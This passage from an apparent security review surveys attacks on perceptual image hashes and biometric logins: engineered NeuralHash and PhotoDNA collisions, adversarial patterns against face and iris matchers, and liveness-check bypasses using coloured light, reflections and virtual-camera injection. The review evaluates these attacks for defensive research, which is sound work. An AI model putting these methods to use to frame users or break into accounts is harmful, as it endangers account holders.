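The dependence may arise from the way NeuralHash uses hyperplanes to turn embeddings into bits. Portraits share a layout and differ mainly in background, hair, pose and lighting, so their embeddings probably occupy a small part of the space. Some hyperplanes miss most of that part, so their bits have the same value for most portraits. Others divide it in similar ways, so their bits repeat much the same information.

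Even so, judging by how uneven the bits are, two randomly chosen faces differ in about 44 of the 96 bits on average. The collisions therefore come from rare pairs that are much more alike than usual. With random hyperplanes, two embeddings at an angle of θ degrees agree in all 96 bits with probability (1 − θ/180)⁹⁶. This is 2⁻⁹⁶ at 90 degrees, about 2⁻³¹ at 36 degrees, and about one in 25,000 at 18 degrees, so a small number of very close pairs can produce nearly all the collisions in a large collection.

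An effective length is therefore an average that hides large differences between images. The 12 collisions on unblurred faces involved 24 photographs, so they were evidently 12 separate pairs, each with a different hash, and no single hash was especially common. But a portrait in a common pose against a plain wall probably has many more close matches than an unusual one. The choice of subject also matters for authenticators, since ai.lock had a much higher false accept rate for toy photographs.

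Much of a PhotoDNA hash similarly does little to distinguish images. Its numbers measure changes in brightness, so areas without edges contribute mostly zeros. When Steinebach hashed simple test drawings, some that differed only in brightness had identical hashes. In his larger test, the closest match between different photographs was a pair apparently taken moments apart. The next closest showed giraffes in the same scene that had moved their heads between shots.

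### From colliding pairs to false accepts

A collision among 2¹⁶ faces can involve any pair in the collection, but an impostor trying to get past a face-matching system must match one given reference, which takes far more than 65,000 guesses on average. At NeuralHash's measured rate, an impostor submitting random portraits would need nearly two billion of them on average to match the reference exactly. For PhotoDNA with a threshold of 175, the number is about 600 million.

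Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel calculate that in a collection of 100 million unblurred faces, about 5.5% would share their NeuralHash with a different picture. For PhotoDNA, the share is 0.5% at a threshold of 150 and 16% at 175. These estimates count matches between any two images in the collection, whereas a content filter compares users' pictures only with a database.

Suppose the database has 300,000 images, the number that Steinebach cites for the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks abuse images. If its entries resembled users' portraits as much as the CelebA photographs resemble one another, these would be the expected rates of false matches:

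| Hash | False matches per pair of faces | Harmless portraits flagged |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, equal hashes only | 1 in 1.6 billion | 1 in 5,400 |
| PhotoDNA, threshold 150 | 1 in 20 billion | 1 in 65,000 |
| PhotoDNA, threshold 175 | 1 in 610 million | 1 in 2,000 |

All three are far above one in 50 billion, the highest misclassification rate that Microsoft, a US child-protection centre and Hany Farid agreed to accept when they set requirements for such a hash in 2008. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report a larger gap because they compare this limit with the shares of images that collide in a collection where any image can collide with any other.

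The table's assumption is also pessimistic. CelebA consists mostly of frontal portraits, more than 70% of which show white people, and the researchers had no access to real abuse images. Apple's own test found 3 false matches in 100 million ordinary photographs, which suggests a much lower rate for typical pictures. If those photographs had collided with the database as often as faces collide with each other, 3 false matches would imply a database of only about 50 images, and the real one was surely much larger.

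Allowing some bits to differ between matching NeuralHash hashes would catch more genuine matches but also increase collisions. With exact matching, NeuralHash missed 64.7% of the duplicates and near-duplicates among the unblurred faces. An authenticator with that false reject rate would be unusable, so its designer would have to allow some differing bits. An impostor would then need fewer than two billion portraits, though the researchers did not measure how many fewer.

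### Collisions made on purpose

An attacker who optimises an image does not have to wait for a rare pair. In principle, the attacker starts from an image y, chooses a reference x and looks for a perturbation δ that makes the total

D(H(x), H(y + δ)) + c × (size of δ)

as small as possible, where the constant c sets how much visible change costs relative to distance between the hashes. A white-box attacker can use gradients for this. Effective length offers little protection here, because the attacker moves steadily towards the reference instead of sampling pictures at random.

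Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer (2020), in *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions*, tried to make pairs of ImageNet photographs produce the same hash. They attacked three simple hand-designed hashes, including pHash, and six built on neural networks. With 256-bit codes and full knowledge of the hash function, they produced exact collisions for 94% to 100% of pairs, while accidental collisions occurred for at most 0.2% of images. The attack worked slightly better when both photographs showed the same type of subject.

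The average structural similarity to the original was only 0.61 to 0.76 for the hashes where they report it, although they call the perturbations minuscule. By that measure, the changes were considerably larger than in the NeuralHash evasion attacks described earlier.

Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer also found that keeping the last steps of a hash secret gives little protection, because once two images become identical at any intermediate step, everything computed afterwards is identical too. For the hand-designed hashes, knowing how the software shrinks the picture was enough to create collisions. Collisions for one neural network also tended to work on hashes that used the same or a similar network. But collisions rarely transferred between hand-designed and neural hashes, so the researchers recommend using one of each.

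In one scenario for attacking content moderation, an attacker alters a picture that moderators are going to ban so that its hash matches that of a popular harmless picture. Once the moderators add the hash to the database, the filter removes the harmless picture everywhere. The equivalent attack on an authenticator would target enrolment. Someone who could influence which reference image a user enrols could supply one with the same hash as a picture the attacker already has.

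People also created artificial collisions for NeuralHash in August 2021. According to Roboflow, they did so within about a day of the news that researchers had extracted the network, and the quality of the images improved significantly a day later. Struppek and colleagues then studied such attacks systematically and showed that small visual changes could give a picture the same NeuralHash as a chosen, different image. An attacker could therefore incriminate a user by sending them an innocent-looking file.

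PhotoDNA took longer to break because its algorithm was secret. Earlier attacks took hours on parallel machines and produced only near-collisions. In 2026, Deryck and colleagues produced exact collisions and second preimages in seconds or minutes on a personal laptop, with success rates at or near 100% on a large and varied set of images. Accepting near-collisions further improved the quality of the altered images.

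Deryck and colleagues describe PhotoDNA as piecewise linear, which means that within certain limits its output changes in proportion to changes in the pixel values. An attacker can therefore calculate a suitable change to an image instead of searching for one. The hash depends only on the sum of each pixel's red, green and blue values, so colours can change without affecting it if each pixel's sum stays the same. They also found it trivial to construct images whose hash is all zeros.

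The news site CyberInsider reported in March 2026 that Microsoft had confirmed that at least some of the attacks work on the deployed version. Deryck and colleagues could also recover the rough shapes in a picture from its hash alone, which matters as much as the collisions for an authenticator. If a login system stored such hashes unprotected, a thief could use them to learn what the secret object looks like and to create a matching image.

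### Checks after the match

Defenders of perceptual hashing reply that a hash match is only the first step. Apple's plan had three further safeguards. An account would first have to reach the threshold of about 30 matches. Apple would then use a second, independent hash to compare low-resolution copies with the database and reject pictures altered to fool NeuralHash. Finally, human reviewers would check whether the pictures showed abuse before Apple disabled or reported the account.

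These safeguards protect well against chance matches. Even at the pessimistic rate of one portrait in 5,400, an account with 10,000 portraits would have about two false matches, far fewer than 30. But this calculation assumes that false matches are independent. People take many similar photographs in a row, and if one matches a database entry by accident, the others may match too. An account could therefore reach 30 more easily than calculated, although the second hash would still have to match and the reviewers would have to agree.

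An attacker who makes collisions deliberately can send 30 as easily as one, so the account threshold adds little protection. The second hash helps as long as the attacker can't optimise against it. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer found that collisions very rarely transferred between different types of hash, which supports this, but they did not test an attacker who targets both hashes at once. In 2021, Roboflow considered it unclear how hard that would be and warned against relying on the second model staying secret. PhotoDNA would now be a poor choice for the second hash because attackers can study a description of it.

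Human reviewers can recognize almost any harmless picture as harmless, whatever caused the match, but review is slow and intrusive. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel point out that users may lose access to their accounts and data while they wait for a decision. They attribute the false positive rate of 0.12% that Meta reported after appeals in 2024 partly to extensive human checking.

An automatic authenticator opens the account after one match, and no person compares the submitted image with the reference image. Requiring several matching images would not help much, because an impostor with one working image could submit slight variations of it.

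Adding a second hash or network of a different type is probably the most useful of the three safeguards to copy. It would be less convenient, since genuine users would have to pass both checks. If each check falsely rejected 5% of genuine queries and the errors were independent, the two together would reject almost 10%. Multiplying the two false accept rates would also overstate the protection against impostors, because both methods may match two pictures with the same layout. A designer could also train a network so that small perturbations provably cannot change its output much, but this limits only deliberate collisions, not natural ones.

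Locking the account after a few failed attempts stops an impostor who is trying random portraits. An impostor who knows the reference image and has a copy of the model can optimise a picture against both beforehand and may then need only one attempt, so the lockout does not stop them.

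## Altered objects and patterns placed in front of the camera

An attacker in front of a login camera can change the scene but cannot directly edit the pixels the camera records, so a picture that fools the system as a digital file may stop working when the attacker prints it or shows it on a screen.

### What the camera does to a perturbation

*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, lists lighting, viewing angle and the limits of printing among the constraints on physical attacks. Printers and screens cannot reproduce every colour exactly. An oblique view distorts the pattern, and distance changes how many pixels it covers. The sensor adds noise, and the phone's software then sharpens, smooths and compresses the result. Patterns on faces have further problems. *Face De-Identification* (2026), another survey, mentions stickers that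 deform on the skin. *ProjAttacker* (Liu et al., 2025) projected patterns onto faces, which required modelling how skin reflects light.

Photographing a perturbation weakens its fine detail most. If a perturbation brightens and darkens alternate pixels by eight steps, a slightly blurred photograph averages neighbouring pixels and the changes cancel out. If it brightens a whole region by eight steps, the same blur hardly affects it.

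This loss can happen even without a camera. Iris recognition software finds the ring-shaped iris and unrolls it into a rectangle before comparing it. In *Outsmarting Biometric Imposters*, Ogino, Kakizaki and colleagues (2024) tried a basic attack that calculated its changes on the rectangle. Converting the rectangle back into a ring cancelled most of the fine changes, and the attack worked on at most 1% of 200 image pairs, even when the altered image was submitted directly as a file.

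Many attacks also stop as soon as the decision changes, which leaves the image only just past the matching threshold, so a small shift in light or framing can undo the attack. Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, adapted four existing attacks to fool a face liveness check. Under simulated changes in framing, light and focus, the altered images fooled the check only 2% to 47% of the time, depending on the attack.

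### Optimising for the average photograph

Attackers can look for a pattern that works on average over many conditions instead of in one exact file. If t stands for one combination of angle, distance, light and noise, the evasion problem becomes:

maximise the average over t of D(H(x), H(t(x + δ))), with the size of δ at most ε.

Researchers call this expectation over transformation. It tends to produce coarse, visible patterns because those survive most conditions. But the attacker has to guess the range of conditions, and the pattern may fail if the real camera behaves differently.

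Averaging also takes many more queries. Cao and colleagues' attack, which changes the colour of the light, needed an average of 76 queries per image when it ignored capture and 24,315 when it accounted for capture. The share of simulated conditions in which it worked rose from 53% to 87%. The four older attacks never succeeded when they accounted for capture. However, the paper sets a limit of 10,000 queries, and if that limit applied to these runs, the older attacks had less than half the queries that the new attack used on average.

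### How much photographs of one place differ

Two photographs of the same scene can have very different hashes, even without an attacker. Hooda, Labunets and colleagues (2022) measured this for NeuralHash and PDQ in *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance*. They wanted to know whether a government could secretly add hashes of a place to a database of banned images, so that phones would report photographs taken there. The experiment also shows how many stored hashes a system needs to recognise one scene.

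The researchers used Instagram photographs of four tourist sites and phone videos of two rooms. They chose hashes to represent each place and then tested them on other people's photographs or on videos from a different phone. The matching thresholds were lenient, at 10% of the bits for NeuralHash and 32.5% for PDQ, and about 1% of unrelated pictures matched something in the database. These are the shares of new pictures that matched:

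| Place | PDQ, 1,000 hashes | PDQ, 20,000 hashes | NeuralHash, 1,000 hashes | NeuralHash, 20,000 hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Pisa | 11% | 21% | 22% | 52% |
| Lennon Wall, Prague | 24% | 44% | 19% | 39% |
| Stonehenge | 23% | 51% | 20% | 53% |
| Pyramids of Giza | 22% | 35% | 15% | 29% |
| Room 1 | 8% | 51% | 29% | 73% |
| Room 2 | 32% | 72% | 74% | 90% |

An authenticator that stored a few reference images would do far worse on such pictures. But the test was harder than a login, because a user logging in tries to repeat the original view, while tourists stood wherever they liked and the videos scanned the whole room. Results were better for the rooms than for the tourist sites, probably because the researchers could choose hashes from 45,000 video frames of each room, compared with 200 to 700 photographs of each site.

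Changes within the rooms reduced the match rates further. With 5,000 stored hashes, new lighting lowered NeuralHash's rate by 34% and rearranged furniture lowered it by 27%, relative to unchanged conditions. For PDQ, the reductions were 40% and 65%. Hooda and colleagues conclude that the hashes cope slightly better with new lighting than with a new layout, but their figures show this only for PDQ. People in the frame also lowered NeuralHash's match rate, from 65% with nobody in view to 22% when a person filled a quarter of the frame and to zero when a person filled more than about 35%.

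The researchers say this happens because these hashes tolerate small changes to the pixels, such as scaling and recolouring, but not changes of viewpoint. They cite earlier work in which a rotation of only 5 degrees changed more than 10% of the bits of both hashes. They also say the hashes tolerate cropping, which overstates PDQ's robustness, since trimming 5% from each side of an image changed almost a third of the PDQ hash's bits in McKeown and Buchanan's test.

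Sensitivity to viewpoint makes false rejects easy to cause, since an attacker who can enter the room need only move the furniture. It may also make deliberate false accepts harder. Hooda and colleagues tried and failed to build an object that would give any photograph containing it the same chosen hash. They suspect that such objects work on image classifiers because classifiers learn to recognise a thing from many viewpoints, so a pattern that fools them keeps its effect as the camera moves. A pattern has no such stable effect on a hash that changes with every viewpoint. But they describe the attempt only briefly, and one failure is weak evidence that nobody could succeed.

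### Being unrecognised and being accepted as someone else

Most measurements of physical attacks come from face recognition, where researchers distinguish evasion, often called dodging, from impersonation, in which the system accepts the attacker as a chosen person. Impersonation should be harder for the same reason that forcing a hash collision is harder than evading a hash match.

*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that allows a direct comparison of evasion and impersonation. It used only image files and had no liveness check. The organisers prepared the attacks on a substitute model and used two of the methods for both evasion and impersonation. Against the three more accurate systems, evasion succeeded in 14% to 41% of cases and impersonation in 6% to 20%, with evasion succeeding about twice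 as often for each system and method. Impersonation succeeded more often against the fourth system, but that system had an equal error rate of 39% even on unaltered pictures.

Impersonation by submitting an image file directly can work much better when the attacker sees the system's scores. In *Breaking High Confidence*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) impersonated more than 92% of their targets against Amazon's Rekognition service, with 100 queries per identity. The confidence threshold was 99, the setting recommended for law enforcement. Their result does not show how many of these images would still work after being photographed.

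In *Ghost Attack*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) compared both aims through a real camera. They used a pane of glass to reflect a target's face over the attacker's, without optimising a pattern or querying the system. They tested five publicly available matchers on 8,482 video frames of 100 people. The table gives the share of frames in which the closest match was no longer the original person, and the share accepted as the reflected person at two false accept rates.

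| Matcher | Evasion | Accepted as the target, 1% false accept rate | Accepted as the target, 5% false accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 45% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| AdaFace | 35% | 5.5% | 8.4% |
| buffalo_l | 35% | 7.3% | 9.3% |
| VGG-Face | 43% | 2.8% | 6.1% |
| ArcFace | 43% | 0.0% | 6.7% |

At the 5% setting, the system accepts about one stranger in 20 without any attack, so the reflection added little. The study's headline figure of 32.75%, for ArcFace, consists mostly of frames that matched someone other than the attacker or the target, which doesn't help an attacker break into a chosen account. But a system that checks a video frame by frame gives the attacker many chances. At the 1% setting, buffalo_l accepted only 7.3% of frames, but 27 of the 100 videos had at least one accepted frame.

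Fitzsimmons and Czajka also report that three liveness checks passed 80% to 96% of the frames with strong reflections. But the "live" faces in the study were photographs on a laptop screen, and a working liveness check should have rejected nearly all of them. The same checks passed 90% to 95% of the frames without any reflection, so the results are better evidence of the checks' failure to detect a screen than of the reflection's effect.

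### Patterns on a phone screen

Earlier physical attacks mostly used printed patterns, which need careful colour calibration. In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) displayed the pattern on a phone that the user held near the mouth. This was an evasion attack, meant to stop a commercial face recognition camera from identifying an enrolled user. They knew nothing about the camera's internals and optimised the patterns on three publicly available face recognition models.

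Five volunteers each tried five patterns five times, for a total of 125 trials per method. The two versions of the new attack succeeded in 56% and 48% of trials, compared with 24% to 28% for three earlier methods. The researchers had expected that using a screen would remove the need for a smooth pattern, but the smoother version succeeded more often. The difference is only ten trials and could be due to chance. With only five people, the rates could also be quite different for other faces.

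According to the paper, the camera still recognised people who held up a blank screen or a random pattern, so the attack did not work merely because the phone covered part of the face. The paper reports no liveness check and says the researchers did not test proprietary defences. They also did not try impersonation. Someone who uses this attack on a login camera only locks themselves out, so the attack is more relevant to surveillance.

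A depth or infrared camera could detect that a phone screen is flat. In *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem with 3D-printed patches that follow the shape of a face. They developed the patches on substitute models and report impersonations that unlocked two phones and passed two access control systems with several sensors, all with liveness checks active. They ran 50 physical tests. The seven earlier studies in their comparison ran between three and 30 each, and only one tested a commercial defence. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) points out that recent physical attacks often still need special equipment or separate optimisation for each person.

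### Irises on paper and electronic paper

Ogino and colleagues tested the same impersonation attack with digital iris images and with images placed in front of a camera. The attacker had a picture of the target's iris and altered a picture of another person's iris to match it. The researchers displayed the altered pictures on an electronic-paper screen or printed them, then photographed them with an infrared camera. The attack used the internal workings of OSIRIS, a publicly available iris matcher, which the researchers set to a false accept rate of 0.1%.

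To get past the liveness check, the attacker added a second pattern in the pupil, optimised with full knowledge of the published check. These are the shares of 200 images that OSIRIS accepted as the target, using the more successful of two pupil patterns wherever a check was active:

| Condition | Electronic paper | Printed paper |
|---|---|---|
| No liveness check | 29.5% | 86.0% |
| Published liveness check | 21.5% | 39.5% |
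| Check retrained on ordinary prints and screens | 18.5% | 58.0% |
| Check retrained on attack images as well | 0% | 19.5% |

The attack succeeded 97.5% of the time when the image was supplied as a file. Printing the image lowered the success rate only slightly, but showing it on electronic paper lowered the rate by more than two thirds, probably because the screen had only about a third of the printer's resolution. No image without a pupil pattern passed any of the liveness checks.

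Retraining the check on ordinary prints made it easier to fool with a print. Retraining it on attack images worked much better, and the researchers also tested this retrained version with patterns designed to fool it. But they made those patterns with the same method as the training images, so a different kind of attack might be more effective.

The attack also worked on a second matcher whose internals it did not use, which accepted up to 40% of prints when no liveness check was active. A third matcher, which compares neural-network embeddings, accepted at most 3.5%. Ogino and colleagues think this network performed poorly on photographed prints and screens in general because its training images looked different. Its low acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that it can resist attacks.

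### Visible attacks that are easy to carry out

At an unattended door camera, an attacker has little reason to hide a perturbation. Cao and colleagues therefore tested a conspicuous attack, shining coloured light on a printed portrait of the target. The portrait already showed the right face, so the light only had to fool the liveness check without preventing a face match. The attacker did not know how the check worked and saw only its final decision.

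Under ordinary light, the check passed 7% of the prints. Coloured light raised this to 96% in the most favourable arrangement, and the paper reports a success rate of 88% for the whole system. By the paper's definition, however, the 88% is a share of the photographs that had passed the earlier checks, so the overall rate would be at most 84%. Another test used one colour for 100 photographs and had a reported overall rate of 87%, which fell to 42% when the camera viewed the print at an angle.

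Commercial products resisted the attack much better. Two companies' liveness checks passed 10.6% and 3.2% of 500 photographs taken under randomly chosen colours. The researchers could not optimise the colours for these products, so an attacker with more access might succeed more often. One obstacle was that the products required the area around the face to be in view, which exposed the edges of the paper.

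Cao and colleagues also surveyed 40 people who work in industry. Visible attacks were considered more harmful than imperceptible ones by 78% of them, and easier to carry out by 98%. Half said that customers had already reported visible attacks. The participants had read descriptions of the attacks and their success rates, including the researchers' own, which may have influenced their answers. Still, the capture tests support their view that an attack's invisibility matters only if the attack is practical.

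Evasion was easier than impersonation in the file competition, but the camera studies do not show the same ranking. At best, 58% of the iris prints passed a liveness check and matched the target, about the same rate at which the phone patterns prevented recognition. But the iris attacker knew how the matcher and the liveness check worked, whereas the phone attacker knew nothing about the camera. The task was easier still in the coloured-light attack, because the print already showed the target.

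### From faces to objects and scenes

All the impersonation tests gave the attacker a picture of the target. That is realistic for faces, which people show in public, but less so for Pixie and ai.lock, where the attacker may not know which object the user photographed. An attacker who has a picture of the object could show that picture to the camera, so an optimised pattern would be useful mainly against a liveness check that rejects plain copies.

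Face and iris systems also locate the subject and align it to a standard position before comparing it, so a pattern on the face or iris reaches the matcher in roughly the same place each time. NeuralHash and PDQ hash the whole frame without this step, which probably makes them harder to fool with a physical pattern but also much less reliable for genuine users. Like a perceptual hash, OSIRIS uses hand-designed filters and compares the results by Hamming distance. It accepted 86% of the altered prints, which suggests that binary codes alone are not a defence. Helping users of a hash-based authenticator line up the object exactly would reduce false rejects but might also make physical patterns more effective.

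ai.lock is probably more exposed than a whole-frame hash because it uses Inception, a network trained to classify objects in varied photographs. Hooda and colleagues mention stickers that made a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Changing a label is a looser goal than matching one user's reference, however. The success rates for faces and irises therefore cannot serve as estimates for ai.lock, though they are a good reason to test it with physical patterns.

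## Photographs, screens and false camera feeds presented as live

Cao and colleagues fooled a login camera by shining coloured light on a printed portrait. The face matcher worked correctly, since the print showed the right person, and a more accurate matcher would have accepted it more reliably. Likewise, ai.lock has no built-in way to reject a good photograph of the user's secret object.

### Two decisions instead of one

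A copyright filter should match a photograph of a screen to the original image, because people film cinema screens and photograph monitors to get round such filters. An authenticator should refuse the same photograph. If x is the original and y is the photograph of the screen, D(H(x), H(y)) is a single number, so no matching threshold can produce both outcomes. An authenticator therefore needs a second test that ignores who or what the picture shows. If L(y) is a liveness score and λ is the lowest acceptable value, the system accepts the query when

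D(H(x), H(y)) ≤ τ and L(y) ≥ λ.

The liveness check usually comes first (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining liveness detection*), and only pictures that pass it reach the matcher. Genuine users have to pass both tests, so a liveness check adds false rejects, as a second hash would.

Liveness detection is much less reliable than matching. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested both in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR). Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that a matcher from the company Paravision made 26 false matches in nearly 8 million comparisons between different people, or about one in 300,000. The company's liveness check, one of the best in the test, let through 1.7% of attacks, or about one in 59. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the people in the matching test were not trying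 to look like anyone else.

### What a liveness check looks for

Rijo divides liveness checks into active ones, which ask the user to do something such as turn the head, and passive ones, which only analyse the picture or video. Both look for physical differences between a person and a copy, and each kind of evidence has gaps:

| Evidence | What exposes a copy | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Prints and screens are flat | Masks and other solid copies |
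| Infrared light | Screens emit almost none, so a face on one looks dark | Prints and masks that reflect it much as skin does |
| Motion | A photograph cannot blink or turn | Recorded videos, and people wearing masks |
| Response to changing light | Skin reflects coloured flashes from the phone at the right moment | Masks, which also reflect light, and any copy in surroundings too bright for the flashes to show |
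| Traces of the copy | Screens cause ripple-like moiré patterns, and prints have dots and edges | Sharp copies, and materials absent from the training data |
| Pulse | Blood flow slightly changes the colour of skin, but not of a photograph | Replayed videos of a real face, which can keep the colour changes; compression and poor light can also hide a real pulse |

Combining several kinds of evidence closes some of these gaps, but measuring depth and infrared directly requires extra hardware. *Multi-Modal Face Anti-Spoofing Attack Detection Challenge at CVPR2019* (Liu, 2019) describes a data set recorded with a special depth camera, with one genuine and six fake video clips for each sample. Many services have to work with whatever camera the customer owns, so NIST (2023), the US standards institute, tested software that needs only ordinary two-dimensional images.

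Most of this evidence is also specific to faces. Objects such as keyrings have no pulse to detect. Motion is more useful for objects. As the user moves the phone, the near parts of a solid object shift more in the picture than the far parts, and software can compare this shift with the phone's motion sensor readings, as Pixie's designers suggested. This check would expose a flat copy of a desk toy but not one of a book cover, which is about as flat as a print of it. The evaluations below all used faces, so their error rates do not carry over to secret objects.

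### APCER and BPCER

The international standard for testing these checks is ISO/IEC 30107-3, whose current edition dates from 2023. It uses the term presentation attack detection, which is slightly broader than liveness detection. Rijo gives the example of an altered fingerprint, which counts as an attack even though the finger is alive.

The standard defines two error rates. *Cascade Forgery Mining Network for Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) describes them as follows:

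APCER = attacks classified as genuine / all attacks

BPCER = genuine presentations classified as attacks / all genuine presentations

APCER and BPCER stand for attack presentation classification error rate and bona fide presentation classification error rate. According to Rijo, testers calculate APCER separately for each type of attack and report the highest value. For example, a check that accepts none of 100 prints, two of 100 screens and 30 of 100 masks has accepted 10.7% of all attacks, but its APCER is 30%. The APCER is more useful because an attacker who knows about the weakness will use a mask.

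Each rate means little without the other, since a check that refuses everyone has an APCER of zero. Some researchers therefore fix one rate and report the other. BPCER20, for example, is the share of genuine users refused when the check accepts one attack in 20. Others report the average classification error rate (ACER), which is the mean of the two. An ACER of 5% could describe a check that accepts 10% of attacks and refuses no genuine users, or one that accepts no attacks and refuses 10% of genuine users.

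APCER measures only the liveness check, and an attack that passes it can still fail to match the reference image. Tests of complete systems use the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), which counts only attacks that pass both the liveness check and the comparison with the reference image.

### When the picture never passed through the lens

All the evidence in the table depends on the camera having recorded a physical scene. In an injection attack, the attacker supplies the data directly. If the attacker injects a stolen recording of the real user, the video shows a real face with real depth and a pulse, and it has no moiré pattern because nobody filmed a screen. A depth sensor doesn't help if the attacker can replace its output too.

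Software that poses as a camera, known as a virtual camera, is common and has legitimate uses, such as adding effects to video calls. Biometric Update's *DHS fears digital injection attacks, seeks solution to secure live video streams* quotes the department's complaint that popular video platforms let a participant switch to a virtual camera without notifying anyone. Criminals already use this or a similar method. In the House Oversight Committee's *Digital Identity Verification Helps Stop Fraud Before It Starts*, a witness describes criminals using publicly available face-swapping software to defeat liveness checks at digital banks and tax preparers.

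One defence is device attestation, in which the phone proves to the server what software it is running. The server sends a fresh random number, and a protected chip in the phone signs it together with a report on the operating system and the app, using a key that never leaves the chip. A valid signature shows that a genuine phone produced the report after the server's request. If the report describes a modified system or a counterfeit app, the server can refuse the login.

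Attestation covers the software only at the time of the report. An attacker who exploits an unknown flaw, or interferes with the app after the report, may still get a valid signature. Many desktop computers and web browsers have no equivalent to phone attestation, so a service that requires it must turn some customers away.

Signing the camera's output protects the picture more directly. If k is a secret key inside the camera and c is the server's fresh random number, the camera sends the image y along with

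Sign(k, y, c).

Changing even one pixel of y makes the signature invalid. Without c, an attacker could resubmit an old picture with its still-valid signature. But phones sharpen, denoise and compress pictures after the sensor records them, which breaks any signature made on the raw data. The phone can sign the finished picture instead, but then the server has to trust all the software that handled it. The protection also fails for any camera whose key an attacker extracts.

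A signature is also valid whether the camera was pointed at a face or at a screen showing that face. Signing therefore forces attackers back to presentation attacks, which the liveness check has some chance of detecting, but it cannot replace that check.

### Asking for something unpredictable

A fresh challenge, such as a request to look left and then cover one eye, defeats a recording made beforehand. It is less effective against a live face swap, in which software puts the victim's face over the attacker's in real time. The attacker performs the action and the false face follows, so a check that only verifies the movement will accept it.

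Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, asked users to perform difficult movements, expecting these challenges to cause visible errors in a false face. Software looked for those errors during the movements. Six volunteers recorded 36 genuine sessions and 72 attacks. In the attacks, one of two publicly available face-swap programs replaced the volunteer's face with someone else's, and a virtual camera fed in the result. The detection software had not trained on the output of either program. The researchers report no attempt to adapt the attacks to the detector.

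The complete system accepted two of 72 attacks (an APCER of 2.8%) and refused four genuine sessions (a BPCER of 11.1%). With so few attacks, the true acceptance rate could be nearly 10% even if the sessions were independent. The estimate is less certain still because the sessions came from only six people. The researchers report the standard's two measures but note that injection is outside its scope.

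They also measured how well the detector's raw score separated attacks from genuine sessions. While the volunteers sat still for two seconds, the AUC was 0.878, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the score was averaged over all the requested actions, the AUC rose to 0.988. Part of this improvement probably comes from averaging more video, since no single category of action exceeded 0.943. The study did not include an equally long recording of people sitting still for comparison.

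The categories differed in how much they helped:

| Requested action | AUC, first program | AUC, second program |
|---|---|---|
| Holding still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Facial expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turning or leaning the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covering part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Two actions at once | 0.932 | 0.867 |

Most of these differences could be due to chance. The clearest is that covering part of the face made attacks with the second program harder to detect than when the person sat still. That program ran with a feature that keeps hands in front of the face intact, which may explain the result, but the researchers did not test it with the feature switched off. An earlier study had found that covering the face exposed 2022 face swaps. A service that chose its challenges based on that study and never retested them could be using one that now makes swaps harder to detect.

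Attackers also responded more slowly. The median time to complete an action was 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions, compared with 4.0 and 3.6 seconds with the two programs. Response time alone gave an AUC of 0.732 per session, which is too low to decide a login but possibly useful as additional evidence. Much of the delay may come from generating and transmitting the false video, so faster hardware could reduce it. A strict time limit would also reject more people who move slowly.

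### A separate standard for injection

Laboratories currently test injection detection against CEN/TS 18099, a European technical specification. A test has two stages, according to iProov (2026), a company that sells liveness checks. Evaluators first look for attack methods, which are ways to get false data into the system. They then use any that work to deliver attack instruments, such as altered videos, and check whether the system detects them. They also test the system with genuine users, because a system that rejected every video would pass the attack stages.

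A product can resist an attack with false video either by blocking the route the video takes or by recognising that the video is false. iProov (2026) announced in February that the laboratory Ingenium had tested its product for 40 days and could not establish any attack method against it. This is good evidence that the product blocks the routes the evaluators tried, but little evidence about whether it would recognise a false video that arrived by another route.

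According to the Swedish standards institute SIS's listing of the current edition, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), the specification does not cover presentation attacks, the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms such as secure chips, or false images that a system rejects for poor quality. A buyer who wants protection from both prints and virtual cameras therefore needs two test reports, and neither examines how well the signing keys used for attestation are protected.

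Testing under the specification is also less established than testing for presentation attacks. Biometric Update's *BixeLab testing activity highlights expansion of biometric assurance* explains that the US laboratory accreditation programme does not yet cover such testing, so the laboratory BixeLab describes its tests only as closely aligned with the specification. According to Rijo, an international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, was still under development in September 2026. The FIDO Alliance's *iProov certified for biometric deepfake protection with Ingenium IAD test* reports that the European text will be the starting point for that standard.

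### Results from the DHS tests

DHS published RIVR's liveness results in March 2026. RIVR tested six active and 12 passive systems against three classes of presentation attack, from class A, the simplest, to class C, which needs special equipment and considerable resources. RIVR uses "active" and "passive" differently from Rijo. Its active systems ran the whole capture process with real users, while its passive systems analyzed pictures that the testers had already collected.

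Most systems accepted too many attacks. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, three of the six active systems and only one of the 12 passive ones stayed within the limit for APCER. Eight of the passive systems met the limit for BPCER, so their main problem was leniency towards attackers. DHS anonymised the results, but some companies identified themselves:

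| System | Attacks accepted | Genuine users refused | Met every limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identy.io (active) | 0% | 3.4% on Android, about 6% on iOS | No |
| Idemia Public Security (active) | 3.3% | 4.8% | Yes |
| Paravision (passive) | 1.7% | below 0.5% | Yes |

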